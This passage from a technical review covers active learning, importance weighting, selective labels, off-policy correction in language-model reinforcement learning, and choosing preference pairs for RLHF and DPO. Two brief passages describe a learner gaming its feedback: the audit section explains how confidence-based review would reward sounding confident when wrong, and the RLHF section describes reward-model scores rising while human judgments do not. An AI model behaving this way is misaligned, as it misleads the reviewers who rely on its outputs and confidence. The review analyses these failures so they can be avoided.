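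E[∇ℓ(z, θ_old)] = η ∇Z(θ_old),

where η is a positive number and Z is a slightly smoothed version of the population's 0-1 risk. The learner is therefore doing gradient descent on the error rate, though its program only ever minimises the substitute loss. (The matrix P makes the descent "preconditioned": it changes the length and direction of each step, but under the paper's conditions the average step still goes downhill.) The exact equation requires a loss that is a straight line near the boundary. For the logistic loss there is a small extra term that vanishes as the band gets narrower.

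The drawback is that the error rate can have several local minima, and gradient descent stops at whichever one it reaches. In the earlier four-group example, the error is 5% at a threshold of 5 and rises to 7.5% on either side before it falls to 2.5% between A and B. A learner that starts near 5 would have to pass through thresholds with higher error to reach the lower minimum. Mussmann and Liang prove that, with enough regularisation and a large enough random sample at the start, uncertainty sampling converges to a point where the smoothed error rate is flat, but this may be a local minimum with a higher error than the best one.

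In a simulation with data from four overlapping clusters, the error rate had four local minima, at about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Logistic regression trained on randomly chosen labelled points settled at about 20%. Uncertainty sampling started from one labelled point per class and could end up at any of the four minima, depending on those two points.

Importance weights would remove the dependence on the starting point, as long as every query probability stayed well above zero. With enough labels, every run would then minimise the population's logistic loss and reach an error of about 20%. This would lower the error of the runs that ended at 30% or 40% and raise it for those that ended at 10%.

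Mussmann and Liang ran logistic regression on 22 real data sets of 10,000 points each, with starting samples of 2 to 7,000 labels. On most of the data sets, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than training on all the data, for most sizes of starting sample. With larger starting samples, the error was lower on average and varied less between runs. Starting from a single label per class, as many active learning experiments do, is therefore risky. The theory assumes a convex loss, which rules out neural networks, so it can't explain the results on digits.

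### Reusing labels chosen for another model

Labels are often used to train a different model from the one that selected the examples. A project may use a small, fast model to select examples because the final model takes too long to retrain after each query, or may collect labels before anyone has decided which model to use. Beygelzimer and colleagues said in 2010 that importance-weighted labels are reusable, because they give an unbiased estimate of any classifier's risk.

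van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, set a stricter standard. They call labels reusable if the second model does better with them, on average, than it would with randomly chosen labels. No method can meet this standard for every pair of models. With a fixed number of labels, querying one region more means querying another less, and some model will need the details of the neglected region.

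One constructed example has four clusters in a row, labelled "+", "−", "+" and "−". The two outer clusters each hold 1% of the population. The best single threshold lies in the middle and gets both outer clusters wrong, so a linear learner mostly queries the middle. A more flexible classifier could get all four clusters right, but it needs labels from the outer ones.

Suppose the linear learner sees 10,000 points, requests 2,000 labels, and queries the outer clusters with probability 0.05. It gets about five labels from each outer cluster, each with a weight of 20. Their total weight of about 100 is correct, but a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 labels from each cluster. Weighting makes five labels count as much as a hundred, but it adds no detail about where the cluster ends. In van Tulder and Loog's experiment, the flexible classifier did worse with the weighted labels than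 with random ones, and the gap was largest when there were few labels.

Large weights can also directly increase the error. In another constructed example, two dense clusters sat inside a sparse ring of outliers with the opposite labels. A linear learner chose which points to label, and a classifier with curved boundaries was then trained on them. With 500 points available, its error was 4.2%, compared with 2.8% for random sampling, and with 10,000 it was 2.1% compared with 1.6%. In many runs, a single heavily weighted outlier distorted the classifier. Van Tulder and Loog had to tune the number of outliers carefully to produce this effect, and it didn't occur with linear classifiers.

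They also ran tests on four public data sets, with a linear learner choosing the labels and six other classifiers using them:

- On Arabic handwriting, one of the flexible classifiers did better with weighted labels than with random ones, and another did about equally well. Both did much worse with labels from plain uncertainty sampling.
- On descriptions of mushrooms, weighted labels were about as good as random ones, while uncertainty sampling was again much worse.
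- On simulated lung cancer data, weighted labels sometimes did worse than random ones, and the same labels often did better with their weights removed.

Removing the weights made the results worse on the handwriting data, so it isn't a general solution. There is also no reliable way to tell in advance which models can share labels. Van Tulder and Loog report that Tomanek and Morik, in a large 2011 study that covered only uncertainty sampling, could not confirm even the intuitive guess that similar classifiers share labels well.

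With enough weighted labels, the second model will still converge to the best one in its class, but with a limited number it may do worse than it would with the same number of randomly chosen labels. Somebody who expects to reuse the labels can set a fairly high minimum query probability. This collects more labels in the neglected regions and limits the weights, but it saves less labeling.

### Large pretrained models

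The digit experiments trained networks from scratch on few labels. A large pretrained model already contains a lot of information about the data, and people usually fine-tune it for only a few passes. Byrd and Lipton's results with BERT suggest that weights will have some effect in that case, but not whether they will improve the model.

Weights can change a larger language model. *PriFT* (2026) reduces the weight of words and word fragments to which the original pretrained model assigned low probability. In one comparison, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters trained on 10,000 medical questions. When the weights were based on the model's current predictions, it moved quickly and far from its original behaviour, because the predictions and the weights reinforced each other. Basing the weights on the original model reduced this drift. But these weights depend on the probability the model assigns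 to the text, not on query probabilities.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses importance weights in pretraining rather than active learning. The models learned from many small mathematical problems, and the weights made rare kinds of problem count about as much as common ones. When the test problems differed greatly from the training problems, the weighting helped a little in some cases and had a negligible effect in others.

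Machnio and colleagues studied how pretrained image features change active learning, but they didn't test importance weights. On CIFAR-100, the mismatch between the labelled images and the population was the main obstacle up to about 5,000 labels. During that phase, a method that queried typical images was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the others. Pretrained features shortened the phase. Choosing a more representative set to label is an alternative to weighting that addresses the mismatch without creating large weights.

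In their tests with pretrained features, Machnio and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. Importance weights helped in the linear regression example, but their effect on a linear model also depends on the number of features. A standard image network such as ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image. With fewer labels than features, a linear classifier can usually fit every label, so the effect of the importance weights would fade with long training, as it does in a neural network. With many more labels than features, the classifier has to make some errors, and the importance weights can affect which ones.

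None of this work compares LURE with the plain average on the same actively chosen labels for a large pretrained model, so the results on digits are weak evidence about whether correction helps or hurts such models. Pretraining may reduce overfitting, which would make correction more useful under the cancelling account. But it may also shrink the sampling bias, leaving less to correct.

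## When only the learner's chosen outputs are judged

In classical active learning, every example has a label whether or not the learner requests it. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the learner skips it, and the learner can come back to it later. Many systems, however, get feedback only on what they themselves did. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a judge can score a language model's answer only if the model writes it. (A judge here is any person or model that scores a learner's outputs.)

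Such a learner influences which inputs get feedback and also determines which outputs there are to judge. Its outputs change as it trains, so the existing labels describe an earlier model's outputs, while the errors that matter are those of the later model. Weights can correct for the choice of inputs much as before, but correcting for the change in outputs requires a different kind of weight, which can become very large.

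### Labels that depend on a decision

Researchers call this feedback selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if it releases the defendant. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same structure in lending and hiring. Selective labels also complicate testing a replacement for the current system because the test data come from the system people want to improve, as D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

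Inverse probability weights would solve this if the bank had decided each application by flipping a coin with known odds. Suppose instead a loan officer meets the applicants and lends to those who seem reliable. Half of the applicants with a certain credit record get loans, and 90% of those repay. Giving each loan a weight of 2 yields an estimated repayment rate of 90% for the whole group. But the officer turned down the less reliable half, and if only 60% of them would have repaid, the true rate is 75%. The bank can tell from its data only that the rate is between 45%, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and 95%, if all of them would have.

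*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only a range when the decision-maker may have seen more than the record contains. It gives a single value only if the decision is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same record, and if every kind of case had at least some minimum chance of getting a label.

Even a complete record may not be enough to correct selection bias. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain that past decisions can leave some kinds of cases with no observed outcomes, and that the standard corrections often fail as a result. If every loan officer rejects applicants without a fixed address, there is no repayment data on them to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps using cases on which experts decide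 consistently, but this helps only if those decisions are right.

Disagreement between decision-makers is useful too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that people are often assigned to decision-makers more or less at random. A lenient loan officer may approve applicants whom a strict one would have rejected, so the lenient officer's files show whether some of the strict officer's rejected applicants would have repaid.

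### Apple tasting

A learner that makes the decisions itself has to balance the harm of a bad decision against what it would learn from it. The simplest mathematical model of this is called apple tasting. For each apple, the learner either tastes it or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as a practical case. People often don't check messages marked as spam, so the filter gets feedback only on the ones it lets through.

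Suppose there are many kinds of apple and only one kind is good. With full feedback, the learner can throw apples away until it is told that one of them was good, so it identifies the good kind after a single mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, this strategy never learns anything, and if the next 10,000 apples are all good, it makes 10,000 mistakes. A learner that instead tastes a random 1% of the apples makes a total of about 200 mistakes, because it tastes about 100 bad apples at most and throws away about 100 good ones on average before it first tastes one.

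Raman and colleagues credit Helmbold and colleagues with the general version of this result, from 2000. If some learner with full feedback tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and throws away at most M₋ good ones, then adding random tasting keeps the expected number of mistakes over T apples below

M₊ + 2√(T · M₋).

In the example, M₊ is 0, M₋ is 1 and T is 10,000, which gives 200. The lack of feedback hurts a learner that usually says no. If every kind except one were good instead, the learner could taste everything until it found the bad kind, and would make one mistake.

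The theory usually assumes that an adversary chooses the order of the apples. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose it, as an employer does when deciding whom to interview next after reading all the applications. This can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. Suppose that an apple is good if it is above some unknown size and rotten otherwise. An adversary can keep presenting sizes the learner is unsure about, so that the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of apples. A learner that chooses the order can start with the largest apple, work down until it tastes a rotten one, and throw away the rest, making only one mistake.

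When only one kind of apple is good, choosing the order doesn't help much, and the number of mistakes still grows roughly as the square root of the number of apples, n. Devale and colleagues prove that when some classifier in the class is perfect, the number of mistakes must stay constant, grow no faster than log n, grow roughly as √n, or grow in proportion to n. In the agnostic setting, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best classifier grows roughly as √n if the class has finite VC dimension, and in proportion to n otherwise.

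### An audit of 10,000 answers

A language model can write far more answers than people can check, so someone has to choose which ones to review. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers and flags 1,000 as uncertain. It is wrong on 30% of the uncertain answers and 2% of the 9,000 confident ones, which makes 300 + 180 = 480 errors, a true error rate of 4.8%. Reviewers check a random 500 of the uncertain answers and a random 90 of the confident ones.

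| Group | Answers | Reviewed | Errors found, on average | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 90 | 1.8 | 100 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 151.8 | | 480 |

The reviewers find errors in about 26% of the answers they check, more than five times the true rate. Weighting each error by the inverse of its query probability gives the correct total of 480 errors, or 4.8%.

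That figure is an average over many possible audits. A single audit has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from the confident group, where each error counts 100 times. There is a 16% chance that the 90 confident answers reviewed include no errors, which would make the estimate about 3%. If the only aim is to measure the overall error rate, the reviewers should check more of the confident answers. Neyman allocation would assign about 430 of the 590 reviews to confident answers and halve the standard error. But the reviewers would then find fewer errors to fix, so the best allocation depends on the purpose of the audit.

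If the reviewers check only uncertain answers, no choice of weights can account for errors in the confident ones. The weighted total is 300, or 3%, whether the confident answers contain no errors or 5,000.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, the reviewers have recognised every error. Suppose they miss half of the errors in the confident answers, perhaps because those answers sound convincing. They now find an average of 0.9 errors in the 90 confident answers they check. After weighting, these count as 90 errors, and the weighted error rate falls to 3.9%. The weights are still correct, because the same reviewers would also have reported 3.9% after checking all 10,000 answers.

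More reviews reduce the sampling error but don't correct the reviewers' mistakes. When most answers are right, false alarms can distort the estimate even more than missed errors. If the reviewers catch every real error but also mark 2% of the correct confident answers as wrong, they add about 176 false errors to the weighted total, and the estimate rises to 6.6%.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes a similar distinction between selection bias and label bias in medical records. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group of patients, the records alone can't show whether the disease is rarer in that group or the doctors are missing it. Finding out generally takes domain experts and sometimes a dedicated experiment.

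For the audit, a more reliable judge could recheck a random sample of the reviewed answers. The sample must include answers that the original reviewers passed. A judge who rechecks only the answers marked as wrong will find the false alarms but none of the missed errors, which is the selective labels problem again.

### Reusing a log of past outputs

The audit measures the model that wrote the answers, but people often want to use feedback on those answers to estimate how a different model would have done. Researchers usually study this as a contextual bandit problem. A context x arrives, such as a visitor to a website. The system takes an action a, such as showing an advert, and sees a reward r for that action only. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that many methods for training language models on human preferences fit this description, with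 the prompt as the context and the answer as the action.

Let μ(a|x) be the probability that the old system takes action a, and ν(a|x) the probability that the new one would. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the standard weighted estimate of the new system's average reward from n logged rounds:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ (ν(aₖ|xₖ)/μ(aₖ|xₖ)) · rₖ.

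If the old system showed an advert to 10% of visitors and the new one would show it to all of them, each click on that advert counts ten times. If the new system would never show it, those clicks don't count. The numerator of each weight is the probability that the new system would show the advert. In active learning the numerator is always 1, because the final classifier has to label every example.

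A new system trained on such a log can get the best possible score by avoiding every action in the log. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that this happens if the feedback is a loss between 0 and 1, because the system's estimated loss is then zero. They fix this by shifting the losses to lie between −1 and 0, so that avoiding the log gets the worst score. They also penalise systems whose estimates vary a lot, since a system very different from the old one can look good by chance. Neither change helps where positivity fails, for example when the old system always chose the same action in a given context.

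#### Clipping

The simplest way to control large weights is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. In the audit, a limit of 60 lowers the average estimate from 4.8% to 4.1% but also reduces its standard error from 1.3 points to 0.8. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, falls from 1.3 to 1.1 points. A limit of 20 is too low. It removes most of the noise, but it lowers the average estimate to 3.4% and raises the typical error to 1.5 points.

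With ten times as many answers and reviews, the noise would shrink by a factor of about three but the bias from clipping would stay the same, so it would be better not to clip at 60. The limit should therefore rise as more data are collected.

#### Doubly robust estimates

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weighted feedback to correct it:

V̂ = (1/n) · Σ [r̂(xₖ, ν) + (ν(aₖ|xₖ)/μ̂(aₖ|xₖ)) · (rₖ − r̂(xₖ, aₖ))].

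Here r̂(x, a) is the predicted reward for an action, r̂(x, ν) is the average prediction over the new system's actions, and μ̂ is the recorded or estimated probability of the old system's action. The structure is the same as in prediction-powered testing, where good predictions reduce the variance. Dudík and colleagues also allow for errors in the probabilities. The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the probabilities are right, provided the predictions come from separate data.

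In the audit, 2% of the confident answers are wrong. Suppose a model predicts 3%, and the log records a query probability of 1.25% when it was really 1%. Each review then gets a weight of 80 instead of 100, so plain weighting gives an error rate of 1.6%. The doubly robust estimate starts at 3% and subtracts 80% of the 1-point difference between the prediction and the truth, which gives 2.2%. Its remaining bias of 0.2 points is the 1-point prediction error multiplied by the 20% error in the weights. But if the judge misses half the wrong answers, the estimate will converge on the error rate in the judge's labels, even if the probabilities are correct.

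#### Adding new labels where the log has few

Someone with an old log can also request new labels. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, consider medical records in which doctors gave a treatment mainly to certain patients. Their learner has m old examples and knows the probability Q₀(x) that the log reveals the label of x. It then watches n new examples arrive. As in CAL, it infers the label if all its remaining classifiers agree. Among the rest, it queries only those with

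Q₀(x) < 2n/m,

because the log already has plenty of labels for the others.

Suppose the log is the 10,000-answer audit, the learner is predicting which answers are wrong, and 1,000 new answers arrive. Uncertain answers had a query probability of 0.5, above the cutoff of 0.2, so the learner requests no more labels for them. Confident answers had a query probability of 0.01, below the cutoff, so it queries all of the roughly 900 new ones if the remaining classifiers disagree about them.

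If the learner weighted the two batches separately, each old label from the confident group would have a weight of 100 and each new one a weight of 1. The 990 labels would have an effective sample size of only about 109. Yan and colleagues instead treat all the labels as coming from one mixed source, with the weight

(m + n)/(m · Q₀(x) + n · Q₁(x)),

where Q₁(x) is the new query probability. This gives every label from the confident group a weight of 11,000/1,100 = 10, and the effective sample size is the full 990.

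They also drop labels whose weights exceed a limit that rises with the amount of data. They prove that the method is consistent and needs fewer labels than an earlier algorithm for the same problem. But the proof assumes that, for patients with the same record, the chance of seeing the outcome doesn't depend on what the outcome is. This assumption fails if the doctors noticed something that isn't in the record. The proof also assumes that the old and new patients come from the same population, whereas a language model in training keeps changing the answers it writes.

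### Weights between two versions of a language model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If somebody wants to reuse feedback on an old model's answer to train a new model, the weight is therefore a product as well:

w = (π_new(token 1)/π_old(token 1)) × … × (π_new(token T)/π_old(token T)),

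where each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the new model gives every token a probability just 5% higher than the old model did, the weight of a 200-token answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

Most answers contain ratios of both kinds, which partly cancel. Suppose each ratio is 1.05 or 0.95 with equal probability. The average squared weight of a 200-token answer is then 1.0025²⁰⁰, or about 1.6, so 10,000 old answers are worth about 6,000 new ones. For a 2,000-token answer, it is about 150, so 10,000 old answers are worth about 70 new ones. *VESPO* (2026) states more generally that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

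An obvious fix is to take the T-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios but ignores the answer's length. If every ratio is 1.05, a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer both get a weight of 1.05, although their exact weights are about 2.7 and 17,000. *VESPO* describes this as a bias that depends on length.

Another option is to weight each token only by its own ratio, but this ignores that the new model might not have written the preceding text. Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, multiplies the ratios up to and including the current token. This removes the bias from the preceding text and has lower variance than the full product, but the weights still grow with length. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) found that single-token ratios often work when the two models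 are close, but can make training unstable or cause it to collapse when the models are far apart.

### Reward models trained on old answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then trains to write answers it scores highly. The reward model learned from the answers people compared but has to score new ones, so its scores can keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stays the same or gets worse.

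Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to the same combination that made the four-group learner fail, a hypothesis class that is too simple and training data drawn from a different distribution than the one the model is used on. If the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, training it on even unlimited comparisons of the old model's answers may not produce the best reward model for the new model's answers.

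The usual precaution is a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, where the reward model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons instead, in the following cycle:

1. Train a reward model on comparisons of the starting model's answers.
2. Train the language model with this reward model for 100,000 samples.
3. Weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current language model is to write both answers, and retrain the reward model.
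4. Continue training the language model, but now penalise its distance from the current version instead of the starting one.

A comparison involves two answers, so its weight is the product of two answer weights. If each is 17,000, the product is about 300 million. Positivity holds because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but weights this large are useless in a finite data set. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised them to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02. As a result, the retrained reward model differs only slightly from one trained without importance weights.

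The whole procedure worked well. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a language model with a billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard RLHF. (A larger reward model stood in for human preferences.) But a separate set of single runs suggests that the weights contributed little:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 59.6% |
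| Standard RLHF with the new distance penalty | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the reference point for the penalty. The weighted reward model added 1.1 points after one retraining, less than the typical variation between runs, and 4.2 points after two. Stronger weights didn't consistently help in another test, where powers between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%. The analysis of why old comparisons mislead the reward model is convincing, but these experiments are weak evidence that weighting fixes the problem.

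*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current model's answers without importance weights, and reports faster training and better results on new prompts.

### Clipped weights or fresh answers

Language models also train on tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes a batch of answers, the program scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. Writing answers is slow, so people usually update the model several times on each batch. Every update after the first therefore uses answers from an older version of the model.

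GRPO, a widely used training method, corrects for this with single-token ratios. It also ignores a token once its ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction training is pushing it. This is another form of clipping, which limits the size of the weights and stops the model from changing too much in response to one batch.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested the effects of removing the importance weights and the clipping separately. They trained a model with three billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch. Removing the weights made little difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. With so few updates, limiting how far the model moved apparently mattered more than correcting the bias.

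Xie, Boluki and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization*, tested larger numbers of updates on a model with four billion parameters. They compared GRPO with a method that has no weights but limits how far each token's probability can move:

| Updates per batch | GRPO, mathematics | GRPO, coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 67% |
| 8 | 86.1% | 38% |
| 32 | 82.4% | 24% |

The unweighted method stayed at about 87% in mathematics and 67% in coding. To find out why, Xie and colleagues repeatedly updated a model on one batch and compared each method's update direction with an estimate from fresh answers. After 16 or more updates, the unweighted method's mean squared error was up to 2.5 times lower than the weighted method's. With four to eight updates, the weighted method was more accurate in one of their two tests. Weighting can therefore help when the answers are slightly out of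 date, but its error grows as the model diverges from the version that generated them.

Weights may be more useful when the log comes from a different system and each weight is a product of only a few ratios. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommendation system on a log of past sessions. Without weights, the system was better at reproducing the logged actions that had turned out well, but its estimated value as a replacement for the system that produced the log was lower. Using several ratios per weight worked better than using one, and capping the weights at 0.5 gave the best results.

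Getting feedback on fresh answers avoids the problem. *RTPO* (2026) trained models to search for information over many steps, and compared fresh continuations with old ones that had clipped weights. Fresh continuations were 5.8, 3.5 and 7.0 percentage points better on three benchmarks and 0.3 points worse on a fourth, where the searches are often shorter. Fresh answers require only computing time when a program does the scoring, but when people do it, they must label each new batch.

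Fresh answers don't guarantee stable training, though. With one update per batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so GRPO's clipping never takes effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training with this setup improved for a while and then collapsed. Xie and colleagues got their best GRPO results with one update per batch, but they used a different model and different tasks.

### What carries over from classical active learning

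It is still essential to record both the probability that the model wrote the answer and the probability that somebody reviewed it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends saving the answer's probability when the model writes it. If someone later reuses answers from a much older version or a different model, the ratios no longer mean what the method assumes, and "nothing in the loss will warn you".

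Dividing by correctly recorded probabilities can still make training less effective. Many organisations use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. When Xie and colleagues divided the training program's probabilities by those recorded during generation, the ratios included these numerical differences, and GRPO's accuracy with eight updates per batch fell from 86.1% to 71.8% in mathematics and from 38% to 4% in coding.

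A minimum rate of random review also applies here. The number of answers reviewers need to check depends on how rare the errors are. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a group where 2% of the answers are wrong, they need to check about 150 answers. If 0.1% are wrong, they need to check about 3,000.

The choice of answers to review should not depend entirely on the learner's confidence. In the audit, reviewers catch half of the errors in uncertain answers and 1% of those in confident ones. If 100 wrong answers move from the uncertain group to the confident group, the expected number of errors caught falls from 50 to 1. Training that penalises each caught error equally would therefore reward the learner for sounding confident when it is wrong. Weights of 2 and 100 make the expected penalty for a wrong answer the same in both groups, but penalties in the confident group are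 then rare and very large. Someone other than the learner can avoid the problem by drawing some answers at random from the whole set. Independent review also helps if the learner writes several answers and submits the one it scores highest, because that score will tend to be too high.

The assumption of a fixed population fails here because updating the model can change its answers. A weighted audit measures the model that wrote the 10,000 answers. If an update raises the error rate of confident answers from 2% to 4%, the estimate from the old reviews will still be 4.8%, and detecting the change will require reviewing new answers.

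## Choosing which answers to compare when training language models

The audit graded answers one at a time, but in RLHF and other kinds of preference training, a judge usually picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r is an unknown reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

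Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues derive it from the usual training objective, which favours answers with high rewards and penalises distance from a starting model. For the model that does best on this objective,

r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

apart from a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, π_ref(y) is the starting model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model to predict the judge's choices. Preferred answers then become more likely relative to rejected ones.

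Collecting comparisons requires choosing the prompts, the models that generate candidate answers, and the pairs of answers to judge. Thirty answers to a prompt form 435 possible pairs, so judging every pair for 60,000 prompts would take about 26 million comparisons. Some methods also select the annotator for each comparison, and this can give one group's preferences more weight than another's.

### Rules for picking a pair

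The closest relative of uncertainty sampling trains several reward models and queries the pair whose difference in reward they disagree about most.

Optimal design, an older idea from statistics, asks how much a set of comparisons would reveal about the reward model's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison adds the information

p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ,

where p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins and Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match but only about 0.05 when p is 95%, so a near-certain comparison is worth about a fifth as much as a close one with the same features. A common version, D-optimal design, picks the set of comparisons whose total information matrix has the largest determinant. This discourages comparisons that repeat each other.

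Other rules pair a good answer with a bad one. By the formula above, such comparisons reveal little about the reward, because the winner is easy to predict. They may still help train the language model, since the judge is less likely to pick the wrong winner and the model gets a clear contrast to learn from.

### Thirty models and nine rules

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested nine rules for choosing pairs of answers on the same prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters wrote one answer each. Twenty small networks on top of a frozen language model predicted each answer's reward, and the spread of their predictions gave a lower and an upper bound on that reward. The rule then picked one pair, the judge compared the two answers, and the small networks were retrained after every 64 prompts.

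The judge was a version of Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. Its judgments matched human annotations 62.7% of the time on a benchmark.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule's comparisons, about 60,000 in all, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. They averaged its improvement over four benchmarks, and separately trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. Gains are in percentage points over the untrained starting model:

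| Rule | Pair it picks | Average gap in rating | Gain, DPO | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two answers | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | best of four random answers, and one of the other three | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | best and worst after judging all 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | always the same large and small Qwen models, with no judge | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
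| InfoMax | the most uncertain outcome | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | two answers that might be the best | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | a likely best answer and its strongest rival | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | one answer that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | the largest gap the bounds allow | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two new rules, beat random selection by 7 to 8 points after DPO. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either rule gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers but paired them with each other, which left little to learn from. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, older models, because their quality was the hardest to predict.

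The evidence that active selection improves reward models is weaker. Melikidze and colleagues chose each active rule's settings from 12 combinations according to benchmark results, while random selection had no such settings to tune. When they repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds each, the average gains after DPO were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far above random. The average reward model gains were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 from random pairs.

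The size of the benefit also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs improved the score by 16.6 points and DRTS by 18.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between training runs. Random selection needed the large data set to come that close to DRTS, so an active rule may still help someone with a small budget.

The choice of candidate answers mattered at least as much as the rule for choosing between them. When only the 15 largest models wrote answers, the gain from DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. Selecting answers that differ greatly in quality isn't possible when all of them are good. When the five largest and five smallest models wrote the answers, the gain was 9.0 points.

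### Conflicting results from other tests

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty using the language model's own gradients. For each pair of answers, it calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to alter the difference in reward that DPO assigns to the two. A pair scores highly if this change points in a direction that earlier pairs haven't covered. Long answers tend to have small gradients, so the method scales all gradients to the same size to avoid favouring short answers. In each round, the model writes three answers to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the method selects the 50 with the highest scores.

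They report higher average rewards than random selection for three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, though in one case the methods finished about equal. The results are plotted as curves, without exact figures. The same reward model supplied the labels and scored the final answers, so the higher scores show that the language model learned faster to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, but people might not like those answers any better.

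Labels can be hard to reuse here too, as van Tulder and Loog found with simpler classifiers. In a side experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same 2-billion-parameter model on two different data sets, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. The preference set that worked best for one version was the worst for the other.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the answers. The active selection rule chose prompts by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and then filtered answer pairs by their difference in reward. The results were similar with four different judges. The study tested only one active selection rule and no models with 70 billion parameters or more.

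This result and that of Melikidze and colleagues may both be right. Thirty models of very different sizes produce answers that differ widely in quality, so a selection rule can find pairs with large gaps, whereas several answers from one modern model are probably closer in quality. The small gain from the 15 largest models fits this explanation, but the apparent success of ActiveDPO, which also uses one model's answers, doesn't.

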